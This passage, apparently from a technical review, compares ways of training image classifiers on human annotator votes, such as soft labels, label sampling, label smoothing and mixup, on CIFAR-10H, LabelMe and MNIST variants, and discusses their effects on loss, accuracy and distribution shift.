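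Label sampling and soft labels have the same expected loss. If $y$ is a label drawn from $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q_y] = \sum_k p_k(-\log q_k) = H(p,q)$$

The expected gradient is the same too. Write $e_y$ for the one-hot vector of the sampled label. The gradient on the logits is $q - e_y$, and since $e_y$ averages to $p$, the gradient averages to $q - p$. Individual steps scatter around that average. As $q$ is fixed within a step, all of the scatter comes from $e_y$:

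$$\mathrm{Cov}[q - e_y] = \mathrm{Cov}[e_y] = \mathrm{Diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

Here $\mathrm{Diag}(p)$ is the matrix with $p$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The total extra variance is the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, $\sum_k (p_k - p_k^2) = 1 - \|p\|^2$. For the deer picture, this is $1 - (0.66^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.08^2)$, or 0.49. For a unanimous picture it is zero, so sampling adds noise only where people disagree.

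The size of that noise matters most late in training. With the early prediction of (0.17, 0.77, 0.06), the squared length of the average gradient is 0.50, about the same as the noise. When the prediction reaches (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the squared length has fallen to 0.006, but the noise is still 0.49. The proof compares single steps taken from the same weights. Noisy steps lead to different weights, so two networks with the same expected loss can still finish training with different weights.

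*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses how such noise affects stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. It compares training on true class probabilities with training on hard labels drawn from them. Both have the same best solution and minimum loss. With true probabilities, every image's gradient is zero at that solution, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks towards zero by a constant factor per step. With hard labels, the bound has a second term, proportional to the learning rate (the step size) and to the gradient noise, so training is only guaranteed to get near the solution.

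Human votes fall in between, because they estimate the true probabilities with some error. Morad and colleagues find that random errors in the target bring back the second term, in proportion to their variance. If the votes are independent draws from the true probabilities, averaging 50 of them cuts the variance to a fiftieth of a single label's, from 0.49 to about 0.01 for the deer picture. The analysis assumes that the errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover biases that annotators share. It also assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities and that the loss surface has a convenient shape.

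On its own, this theory suggests that sampled labels should do worse than soft ones. In practice they might not, because the term that puts them at a disadvantage shrinks with the learning rate, which researchers usually lower towards the end of training. A network that can memorise its training images may also benefit from a target that keeps changing.

### Sampled labels on CIFAR-10H

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods using only the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10H, with 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from a common family of image networks, from scratch for 200 epochs. The main comparison covers ten seeds, each with a different random split and starting weights. Its primary measure is soft negative log-likelihood, the paper's name for the cross-entropy between the human label distribution and the prediction on the evaluation images.

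They included two standard methods that need no human votes. *Label smoothing* moves a little probability from the labelled class to all the others. *Mixup* blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training method | Cross-entropy to human votes | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy correlation |
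|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Label sampling | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.25 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |

Soft labels and label sampling are practically tied, since their cross-entropy differs by only 0.004 and the variation between seeds is about 0.025. Both clearly beat the majority label on every measure except accuracy, where they lead by little more than a percentage point. The ranking depends somewhat on the measure. Mixup has the highest accuracy but the worst calibration. It also has a slightly better Brier score, which adds up squared differences between predicted and human probabilities (0.150, against 0.155 for soft labels and label sampling).

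In a second comparison, with five seeds, multipass reached a cross-entropy of 0.494, and 0.492 with the votes in a different order, so the order evidently doesn't matter much. Neither result differs significantly from label sampling.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then shuffled the human label distributions between images before sampling from them, so a truck might get the votes of a frog. Accuracy fell to 12% and the cross-entropy rose to 2.297, almost exactly the score for giving all ten classes equal probability (2.303). The general amount of disagreement in the dataset is therefore useless unless each distribution stays with its own image. But the shuffling also destroys the information about what each picture shows, so any classifier would fail on these labels. Shuffling only among images with the same majority label would have shown whether the details of the disagreement matter once the top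 class is right.

#### Fewer votes per image

To imitate cheaper datasets, they also trained on 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image, drawn at random from the human label distribution. All entries in this table are cross-entropies averaged over five seeds.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Label sampling | Multipass | Multipass, other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
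| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.523 |

Hard labels delivered one at a time beat soft labels in all twelve comparisons. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh suggest that how the target is delivered matters more when it is poorly estimated from a few votes. The improvement does tend to be larger for images whose sampled votes are further from the full distribution, but the correlation is weak (0.05 to 0.16).

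The averages don't fit this explanation very well. Label sampling gains 0.026 with 5 votes and 0.034 with 50, but the gain should shrink as the number of votes grows. Fifty sampled votes are also nearly as good as the full distribution, so soft labels should score about 0.510 in the last row, as they did in the main comparison, but they score 0.563. That unexplained difference is bigger than any gain in the table. It may come from the particular splits. If so, comparisons within a row are still fair, because all methods share the same splits for a given seed. I would not put much weight on the trend across rows.

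Five seeds are also too few for any of the twelve comparisons to reach statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently one way. With five pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, which occurs when all five agree, as they did in nine of the comparisons. The Holm correction, which guards against chance findings among many tests, requires at least one p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and that would take at least eight seeds. In the two-sided version of the test, even the collapse to 12% accuracy has a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The consistent direction is decent evidence that hard delivery helps here, though the twelve comparisons share their soft-label runs and two of the three methods differ only in the order of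 votes. The evidence also comes from one dataset and one network, with sparse votes simulated from a dense pool of unusually careful ones.

To work well, label sampling has to draw new labels often. Drawing a new label every epoch gave a cross-entropy of 0.503. Keeping each label for 5, 10 and 50 epochs raised it to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. At 50 epochs per label, training uses only four votes per image, and the network has 50 epochs to memorise each one.

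#### Flatter minima

Label sampling and soft-label training tied in the main comparison, but they led to different final weights. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured how sharply the loss curves upwards around those weights. In the steepest direction, the curvature was about 105 after label sampling and 242 after soft-label training. The loss also rose by about 2 along a straight line between the two networks' weights, so the networks had settled in separate basins.

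This experiment gives limited support to the common view among researchers that flat minima are associated with better performance on new data. The network trained on shuffled distributions was the flattest, with a curvature of 18, but it had learned almost nothing. Randomness in the labels does not seem to cause the flatness, because Multipass follows a fixed list and ended up as flat as label sampling, at about 104. Both methods use a hard label that changes from epoch to epoch, and why that should lead to flatter minima remains open.

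The flatter networks were also slightly better at recognising images from outside the ten classes. One test mixed in pictures from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, and scored how well the network's outputs separated them from familiar ones. On one common measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, label sampling scored 0.819 and soft labels 0.810 (p = 0.019). Differences on most other measures were smaller. On photographs of house numbers, hard delivery was ahead on five of six measures, but that comparison used five seeds for one method and ten for the other, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh present it as descriptive only.

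## Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

Peterson and colleagues found in 2019 that training on human votes helped a network classify pictures it had never seen. They also found that the benefit grew as the test pictures became less like the training pictures. Later experiments support this claim fairly well for cross-entropy but only weakly for accuracy.

### The 2019 experiment

Peterson and colleagues tested eight convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters: VGG, ResNet, a variant of ResNet with reordered operations, Wide ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, PyramidNet and Shake-Shake. They trained each design from random weights on the human label distributions, and again on the original hard labels as a control. They divided the 10,000 pictures of CIFAR-10H into ten parts of 1,000, trained on nine and held out the tenth, then repeated this until each part had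 been held out once and averaged the results. Each run lasted up to 150 epochs. Of the four learning rates they tried, 0.1 worked best in every case, so neither kind of label benefited from a better-tuned learning rate.

The test sets differ from the training data by increasing amounts. The closest is CIFAR-10's own training set of 50,000 images, which can be used for testing because the networks were trained on CIFAR-10's test set instead. The next closest is CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers built to check whether years of work on the same CIFAR-10 test images had inflated scores. Its images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's, the Tiny Images collection, and match CIFAR-10's mix of subclasses. It has two versions of 2,000 images each, v4 and v6, and only v6 has the same number of images in every class. The versions share 90% of their images, so they are nearly the same test.

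CINIC-10 differs more from CIFAR-10. Peterson and colleagues used its 210,000 images from ImageNet, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, in classes equivalent to CIFAR-10's ten. For the most distant test, they built ImageNet-Far from ImageNet classes that fit the ten categories only loosely. Its deer class includes ibexes and gazelles, and its horse class includes zebras.

They expected the votes to help more as the difference between the training and test images (*distribution shift*) increased, and they present this as a prediction of their derivation of the soft-label loss. But the derivation assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, so it gives no reason for the benefit to grow with the shift, and only the experiment supports that part of the claim.

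Training on votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the less familiar ImageNet-Far images. All eight networks improved on every test set. The gain on ImageNet-Far was twice as large in percentage points but smaller as a share of the errors, since training on votes removed about 4% of the errors there and about 6% on CIFAR-10. Some of the gain may also come from mode shift, because the votes change the top label of about 80 pictures.

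Loss improved much more than accuracy. Cross-entropy, measured against each test set's single labels, fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (29%) and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far (38%). The gain grows as the test images become less like the training images, in both absolute and percentage terms.

The hard-label networks' cross-entropy of 2.9 on ImageNet-Far is worse than the 2.30 they would get by giving all ten classes equal probability, even though they chose the right class for half of the images. They scored this badly because they were so confident in their wrong answers. If their right answers added nothing to the loss, the wrong ones would average 5.7 nats each, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 0.3%. The same calculation gives 2.5% for the soft-label networks. On these assumptions, the soft-label networks' two extra points of accuracy explain only about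 0.1 nats of their 1.1-nat improvement, and the rest comes from being less confident when they are wrong. Lower confidence is also reasonable on this test set, which labels ibexes (goats) and gazelles (antelopes) as deer.

Peterson and colleagues also introduced *second-best accuracy*, the share of pictures for which the network's second most probable class matches people's second most common choice. For the deer picture, that choice is deer. Only the held-out CIFAR-10H pictures have the votes needed to compute this measure, and on these, soft-label training raised it by about 5 points on average. A larger gain than in ordinary accuracy is to be expected, because a hard label contains no information about the second choice. The measure is rough because more than a third of the pictures have unanimous votes and therefore no second choice, and on a picture with one dissenting vote, that vote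 alone determines the second choice.

Peterson and colleagues also tested stronger networks, which they made by training the eight designs on the 50,000 ordinary labels and then fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10H, with either the votes or the original labels. They report that the votes caused no loss in accuracy. The table shows cross-entropy against the original labels, averaged over the eight networks.

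| Fine-tuned on | Held-out CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10.1 v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Human label distributions | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Training on human votes slightly raised the loss on familiar images for seven networks and left it unchanged for one, but it lowered the loss on new images for all eight. A strong network is nearly always right about familiar images, so making its predictions less confident raises its loss a little. Less confident predictions lower the loss on new images because the network makes more mistakes there.

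### A one-point gain and a twenty-point spread

In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma and colleagues ran their own comparison on CIFAR-10H. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on 7,000 of the images for 65 epochs, tested it on the other 3,000, and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Training target | Accuracy | Cross-entropy to human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 65.2% | 2.61 |
| Majority label | 65.7% | 2.63 |
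| Human label distribution | 66.6% | 1.11 |
| Individual votes, with a model of each annotator | 68.3% | 3.51 |

The method in the last row, which Rodrigues and Pereira proposed in 2018, adds a layer to the end of the network during training. The layer uses a separate weight matrix for each annotator to convert the network's output into a prediction of that annotator's answer. It can therefore learn individual habits, such as one annotator's tendency to call deer horses. The researchers remove the layer before testing.

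This method had the highest accuracy in the table but by far the worst cross-entropy. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, Sevetlidis (2026) explains why a predictor can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If one picture is 51% likely to be a dog and another 99%, "dog" is the best answer for both, but a good cross-entropy requires different probabilities for them. On a held-out part of CIFAR-10H, Sevetlidis calculated the score of an ideal predictor that is given only each picture's majority label and outputs the average vote distribution for that class. Its accuracy against the majority labels is 100%, but its cross-entropy is 0.243, well above the minimum of 0.147.

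The later survey by Uma and colleagues covers more training methods on the same data and adds significance tests. Soft labels again gave significantly higher accuracy than original labels, 66.5% compared with 65.6%. Other ways of using the same votes changed accuracy more. One method presented each class that received votes as a separate hard-label example and multiplied its loss by the number of votes. Accuracy was 68.5%, although the best possible prediction for an image is the same as with soft labels. Using soft labels with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy gave 63.5%, below the result for original labels.

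Accuracy varies even more between studies of CIFAR-10H.

| Study | Single label used | Accuracy, single label | Accuracy, human label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma and colleagues (2020) | Original | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Sevetlidis | Majority | 67.4% | 76.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | Majority | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Peterson and colleagues | Original | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | Majority | 85.7% | 86.9% |

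The training recipe probably accounts for most of the range in accuracy, although the studies also differ in their networks and test images. Singh and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose harder pictures. With majority labels, Uma and colleagues' ResNet reached 65.7%, while Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's smaller ResNet reached 85.7% with only 1,000 more training pictures. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained for 200 epochs instead of 65, lowered the learning rate smoothly towards zero, and used randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also adapted the network's first layers to small images, which would otherwise lose much of their detail in those layers.

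If improving the training recipe adds twenty points of accuracy and using the votes adds one, anyone who mainly wants accuracy should improve the recipe first. A gap that small could also arise because a particular recipe happens to suit one kind of target better. But if soft labels merely made up for poor training, the gap should shrink as the baseline improves. Instead, it is about as large at the top of the range as at the bottom: 1.4 points for Uma and colleagues, 1.0 for Peterson and colleagues and 1.2 for Gheibi and Ghazizadeh. Peterson and colleagues' result is also the most precise of the three, because one point on their test set is 500 pictures, while 1.2 points on Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's 2,000 test pictures is about 23.

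The nine-point gain in Sevetlidis's experiment is an outlier. It comes from three seeds, and the 95% intervals are wide enough to overlap slightly, at ±6.8 points for the hard-label network and ±2.5 for the soft-label one. The improvement in cross-entropy is clearer, since cross-entropy fell from 0.99 to 0.77 and the intervals don't overlap.

### When the crowd and the original labels disagree

On CIFAR-10H, a network loses almost no accuracy by training on the crowd's labels, because the majority label nearly always matches the original one. Crowd labels are less reliable for the LabelMe photographs of streets and landscapes, which have about 2.5 votes each. The average annotator chose the original label 69% of the time, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H. In a 2020 paper, Uma and colleagues trained a small classifier on features from a pretrained VGG network, using 8,882 photographs for training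 and 1,118 for testing.

| Training target | Accuracy | Cross-entropy to human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 97.2% | 4.86 |
| Majority label | 80.4% | 3.07 |
| Individual votes, with a model of each annotator | 83.5% | 2.80 |
| Soft labels (softmax of the counts) | 84.9% | 1.64 |

Training on the original labels gives an accuracy more than twelve points higher than training on the annotators' votes. However, the test also uses the original labels, and for about a tenth of the photographs no annotator chose that label. A network trained on the votes learns to use "street" and "inside city" as the annotators did, so it loses points where the dataset's makers divided those categories differently. When the votes are used for testing instead, training on the original labels gives the worst result, with a cross-entropy almost three times that of training on soft labels. A better network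 would not remove this conflict, because the original labels and the votes differ.

Soft labels beat majority labels on LabelMe by 4.5 points, much more than on CIFAR-10H. In their survey, Uma and colleagues also tried discarding photographs on which annotators agreed less than average and training on the majority labels of the rest. This was more accurate, at 86.1% compared with 84.7% for soft labels in the same set of experiments. The same filter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 65.3% to 64.0%. Low agreement among two or three unreliable votes often suggests that the majority label is wrong, but among fifty careful votes it more often suggests that the picture is ambiguous, and discarding it loses a useful example.

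### Pretrained networks and distribution shift

Many practitioners now start from a network pretrained on millions of images, and the accuracy gain from soft labels then seems to disappear. Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier on fixed features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and found no significant difference in accuracy between soft and hard labels (p = 0.55). Their training and test images both came from CIFAR-10H, so the experiment did not involve distribution shift.

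*Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025) appears to report the only published test that combines human votes, a modern pretrained vision network and distribution shift. Wright and Augenstein studied one image task and three language tasks. For each, they compared majority labels with seven ways of turning votes into soft labels, and with the average of the seven resulting soft labels.

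They measured uncertainty mainly by the cross-entropy against the test set's single labels after *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's logits by one number. They chose the number that minimized the loss on half of the test set, then computed the loss on the other half. Scaling leaves the top class unchanged but corrects a network that is too confident overall. Any advantage that remains must come from better estimates of which pictures are uncertain or which other classes are plausible. To assess the predictions themselves, they reported the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. Averaged over classes of equal size, F1 is usually close to accuracy.

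In the image task, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million weights on CIFAR-10H, tested it on the same 210,000 CINIC-10 images that Peterson and colleagues used, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

| Training target | F1 | Cross-entropy after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 84.4 | 0.527 |
| Human label distribution | 84.5 | 0.488 |
| Softmax of the counts | 84.6 | 0.520 |
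| Dawid and Skene's probabilities | 84.5 | 0.522 |
| Average of seven methods | 84.7 | 0.500 |

No difference in F1 is significant, but keeping the annotators' disagreement in the target lowered the loss. The plain human label distribution and two variants that give more weight to reliable annotators had the lowest loss, at 0.489. The softmax of the counts and Dawid and Skene's model both turn fifty votes into a nearly hard label, and their loss was only slightly lower than that of majority labels.

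The reduction from 0.527 to 0.488 is about 7%, much smaller than the 29% to 38% that Peterson and colleagues found without temperature scaling. The networks differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a smaller gain if most of the earlier improvement came from reducing general overconfidence, which temperature scaling can also do by adjusting a single number.

The experiment is also a poor test of how soft labels affect pretrained networks on new images. Wright and Augenstein fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, the source of these CINIC-10 images. The network had probably seen many of them at full size, with labels, so the test images may have been more familiar to it than the training images.

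In the language tasks, the plain vote shares were not a dependable improvement over majority labels:

- **Whether one sentence follows from another:** F1 rose from 60.7 to 68.3, but there were only 800 training examples and the scores varied so much between seeds that the difference is not significant. The loss rose from 0.596 to 0.637.
- **Tagging parts of speech:** with training on tweets and testing on newspaper articles, F1 fell from 69.8 to 68.5 and the loss hardly changed.
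- **Detecting toxic comments:** here the shift was in who did the labelling. F1 rose by about half a point, and the loss rose from 0.459 to 0.613.

Averaging the seven kinds of soft label gave a lower mean loss than majority labels in all three language tasks, though only the gain on toxic comments was statistically significant. The paper's title is based on this result, but the support for it comes more from text than from images, where simple vote shares did better than the averaged labels.

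The 2019 claim about accuracy therefore holds only for networks trained from scratch on fewer than 10,000 pictures, which gain one or two points. The claim about loss is better supported, because loss on unfamiliar images also improved in the fine-tuned networks and, to a lesser extent, after pretraining and temperature scaling.

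## Whether the human information matters or any soft label would do

Training on human votes lowers a network's loss, but the votes do more than add information about how people saw each picture. They soften the targets, which discourages overconfidence whatever the softening is based on. They also show which classes people tend to confuse, such as cats and dogs, and correct some labels. When researchers fine-tune a pretrained network on CIFAR-10H, the network also trains on 9,000 pictures that are new to it.

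To test these explanations, researchers train comparison networks with one of the suspected benefits but without the votes on each picture. The deer picture has a different target in almost every comparison.

| Possible explanation | Comparison | Target for the deer picture |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pictures | Same pictures, original labels | Deer 1 |
| Corrected labels | Majority labels | Dog 1 |
| Softness alone | Label smoothing | Deer 0.955, every other class 0.005 |
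| Similarity between classes | Class-average votes | Average vote on all deer pictures |
| Judgments of this picture | Human label distribution | Dog 0.66, deer 0.26, horse 0.08 |

The label smoothing in the table spreads 5% of the probability evenly over all ten classes, so a ship and a dog count as equally likely alternatives. For the class-average labels, Peterson and colleagues added up the votes on all pictures of a class and rescaled the totals. The whole dataset then has only ten different targets, so the deer picture gets the same one as the clearest deer, with most of the probability on deer.

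If label smoothing works as well as human votes, there is no reason to pay annotators. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) applies the same standard to *knowledge distillation*, in which a "student" network trains on a "teacher" network's output probabilities. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton regard distillation as useful only if it helps the student more than label smoothing, which needs no teacher. Their experiments also suggest that the details of a soft label matter. Teachers trained with label smoothing were more accurate, but their students did no better than networks trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes worse. Smoothing had erased the information in the teacher's outputs about how much each picture resembled the other classes.

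### Fine-tuning on the same pictures

Peterson and colleagues compared most of these targets on their eight pretrained networks. They fine-tuned each network for 150 epochs with original labels, class-average labels, human label distributions or label sampling. They also tried mixup, which blends two pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their original labels:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

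With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup gives a deer blended with a truck a target of 0.7 deer and 0.3 truck. The softness therefore depends on which pictures happen to be paired, and a deer is as likely to be paired with a truck as with a dog. Mixup draws a new $\lambda$ at random for each blend, and a setting $\alpha$ controls how often the mix is close to even. The researchers searched ten values of $\alpha$ for each network, so the comparison was fair to mixup.

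The table shows cross-entropies averaged over the eight networks. The first two columns use held-out CIFAR-10H pictures, and the last uses CIFAR-10.1 v6.

| Fine-tuned on | Against human votes | Against original labels | CIFAR-10.1 v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained only) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Original labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Class-average votes | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
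| Human label distributions | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Label sampling | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The extra images account for more than half of the improvement in loss on CIFAR-10.1. Fine-tuning on them with their original labels lowers the loss from 0.54 to 0.45, while fine-tuning on them with human label distributions lowers it to 0.39.

Training on image-level votes is best for predicting how people will vote on a new picture, and it gave the closest match to the held-out votes in all eight networks. The lowest possible score is about 0.17, the average entropy of the votes. On average, networks trained on image-level votes scored 0.13 above this minimum, and those trained on class-average votes scored 0.21 above it. The difference of 0.08 is about what one would expect, since Sevetlidis's ideal predictor, which also used class-average votes, scored about 0.10 above the minimum. So votes on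 single pictures carry information that class averages lack, and networks can apply much of it to pictures they have not seen.

On CIFAR-10.1, class-average votes do almost as well as image-level votes (a loss of 0.40 compared with 0.39), and mixup, which uses no votes, has a loss of 0.41. At least one of these two alternatives had a lower loss than image-level votes in three of the eight networks: mixup for ResNet, class-average votes for PyramidNet, and both for the ResNet variant with reordered operations. Label sampling did better than either alternative, with the lowest or tied-lowest loss in seven networks. However, CIFAR-10.1 has only one label per picture, so the loss doesn't reward a network for predicting which other class people would have chosen.

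The paper's text presents a more consistent case for human votes than its table supports. The text says mixup is less effective than any method that uses human information, but mixup matched the held-out votes better than class-average labels did in ResNet, its variant and DenseNet. The text also says mixup is better than original labels alone, but it was worse in ResNeXt (0.47 compared with 0.46) and Shake-Shake (0.63 compared with 0.51). Mixup's results varied widely between architectures. It nearly equalled image-level votes in ResNet (0.36 compared with 0.35) but left Shake-Shake further from the votes than before fine-tuning.

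In all eight networks, training on class-average labels raised the loss against the original labels more than training on human label distributions did. That makes sense, because class-average labels give some probability to other classes for every picture of a cat, even an obvious one, while human label distributions put all the probability on one class for the third of pictures where everyone agrees.

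Peterson and colleagues did not report training any students by distillation. They combined the predictions of all eight pretrained networks and measured how closely these matched the human votes. The ensemble scored 0.41 (lower is better), which was better than the best single pretrained network (0.46) but worse than every network trained on image-level votes (0.35 at most). Disagreement among networks therefore poorly approximates disagreement among people, although the ensemble was at a disadvantage because its members had not trained on the 9,000 extra pictures. The result doesn't show how well a student trained on the ensemble's outputs would do on new pictures.

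### Softening labels without asking anyone

Peterson and colleagues left label smoothing, the simplest way to test softness alone, out of their comparison. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh included it when they compared networks trained from scratch. Their baseline used majority labels, so corrected labels can't explain any of the improvement over it. Smoothing gave just under half the improvement in cross-entropy that the votes gave, and mixup gave about 80%. Both are stronger tests than the shuffled votes in the same study, which put the wrong class on top for most pictures.

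Collins and colleagues used cruder substitutes. They trained three kinds of network on 7,000 CIFAR-10 pictures but changed the labels of only 900, most of them highly contested. The table gives the cross-entropy to human votes on 3,000 held-out pictures, averaged over five seeds for each network, with 95% intervals.

| Labels on the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy to human votes |
|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 ± 0.18 |
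| Random labels | 1.77 ± 0.16 |
| Uniform labels | 1.60 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.33 ± 0.07 |

Collins and colleagues don't define the random and uniform labels. "Uniform" most naturally means an equal probability for all ten classes, which carries no information about what a picture shows. If so, about 60% of the improvement came from no longer training the network toward a single answer for 900 difficult pictures. Random labels produced more than a third of the improvement. The remaining drop, from 1.60 to 1.33, depends on what people saw, and it is larger than the uncertainty in the results. However, all of these networks were weak, and the one trained on hard labels scored barely better than the 2.30 that predicting equal probabilities would give.

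In an appendix, Collins and colleagues also smoothed the labels of all 7,000 training pictures and reached 1.37. Sampled votes on just the 900 pictures reached 1.29, a difference well within the uncertainty. Smoothing had one advantage in that it softened nearly eight times as many labels, at no cost. On a separate test of 100 pictures, most of them contested, smoothing scored 2.67 and sampled votes 2.46. The larger gap is consistent with people's judgments mattering most on difficult pictures, but the intervals again overlap.

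A fair test of whether any soft label would do should also match the average softness of the human labels. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) used label smoothing of 5%, the average share of CIFAR-10H votes outside the top class, and of 20%. They trained networks on very few images, where they expected soft labels to help most.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy, 80 pictures per class | Cross-entropy, 8 pictures per class |
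|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing, 5% | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Label smoothing, 20% | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Typicality ratings | 2.10 | 2.25 |

With 80 pictures per class, the two versions of smoothing gave 54% and 69% of the improvement that the votes gave. With eight per class, the stronger version did slightly better than the votes, but this comparison means less because a network trained on 80 pictures in total has learned very little.

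The last row shows that not all human information helps. Sucholutsky and colleagues showed people each picture with its original label and asked how typical it was of that class. They treated the rating as the probability of the class and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine. Networks trained on these labels did worse than those trained on hard labels, even though the typicality labels were soft, varied from picture to picture and came from about 350,000 human ratings. Typicality is the wrong quantity to use as a probability, because a strange-looking ship may be very untypical and still certainly be a ship.

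The same study tested which labels reflect how similar pictures look to people. People rated the similarity of pairs of pictures from two sets of 100, chosen because their classes were ambiguous. The researchers then used each kind of label to arrange the pictures in a space and compared the distances between pictures with the ratings. Softer human labels generally matched the ratings better, up to a point. Smoothing hard labels gave no improvement, as expected, because it adds the same probability to every other class and so doesn't show which of them a picture resembles.

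In the more comparable tests, softness alone therefore explains about half to two thirds of the reduction in loss for networks trained from scratch. The rest is harder to remove, since part of the advantage of training on human votes remained after temperature scaling in Wright and Augenstein's experiment.

### Separating corrected labels from soft ones

CIFAR-10H is poorly suited to testing the effect of correcting labels because it has few labels to correct. In the experiment by Uma and colleagues, networks trained on majority labels matched the human votes no better than networks trained on the original labels. The effect could be much larger in a dataset with more doubtful labels. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that earlier studies did not separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of softening them, and they built two small datasets to separate the two.

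One dataset contains handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other contains artificial digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, which a neural network generated by blending two digits into one picture. The labels in Ambiguous-MNIST are a classifier's output probabilities. So the original labels are hard in the first dataset and soft but machine-made in the second. Pavlovic and colleagues chose about 5,500 pictures in total that were easy, ambiguous or hard for a small network to learn. Accuracy on their selection is lower than usual because ordinary MNIST contains far more easy digits.

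About six annotators judged each picture, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The researchers excluded anyone who misread one of three clear test digits. The main text lists 480 annotators, while an appendix lists 160. The larger number fits the data, since the pictures received about 33,600 sets of answers and each person judged about 70 pictures.

To turn the answers into a soft label, they gave each "yes" a weight of 1 and each "unsure" a weight of 0.5, rescaled each person's weights to sum to 1, and averaged over people. Someone who answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributes two thirds to 7 and one third to 1. Rejecting all ten digits counted as a vote for an eleventh class, "not a digit". Counting "unsure" the same as "yes" gave similar results.

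The new answers changed the top label of about 3% of the MNIST pictures and about 33% of the artificial ones. A changed label need not mean that the original was wrong, because MNIST labels record the digit the writer meant, and a digit meant as a 7 may look like a 1 to everyone else.

#### The split in accuracy

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the human soft labels. The change in accuracy from original to majority labels measures the benefit of relabelling, and the change from majority to soft labels measures the benefit of softness. They tested all networks against the new majority labels and reported results separately for pictures on which all annotators agreed and pictures on which they disagreed. The ranges below cover the three networks, each averaged over six seeds.

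| Test pictures | Gain from relabelling (points) | Gain from softness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Artificial digits, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Artificial digits, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, nearly all the gain came from softness. The exception is the smallest network on disputed pictures, which gained 1.7 points from relabelling and 0.9 from softness. Most of the MNIST gains are small compared with the variation between seeds, but the gains of the two larger networks on disputed pictures are statistically significant.

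Relabelling mattered much more for the artificial digits, particularly those on which people agreed. Many of these had a machine-made label that no annotator would have chosen, and training on the human majority removed the conflict. Relabelling helped less on disputed pictures, which often had no clear majority label. Soft labels added at least four points in every case. They helped even on unanimous test pictures, whose own votes are hard labels, so what the networks learned from disputed training pictures also helped them classify clear ones. Only about 80 of the artificial test pictures were unanimous, so soft labels corrected between three and six of them.

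#### The split in fit to people

The KL divergence from human soft labels to predictions gives a different split. These results cover disputed pictures and come from LeNet, an early convolutional network and the best of the three.

| Training target | MNIST | Artificial digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.21 | 1.61 |
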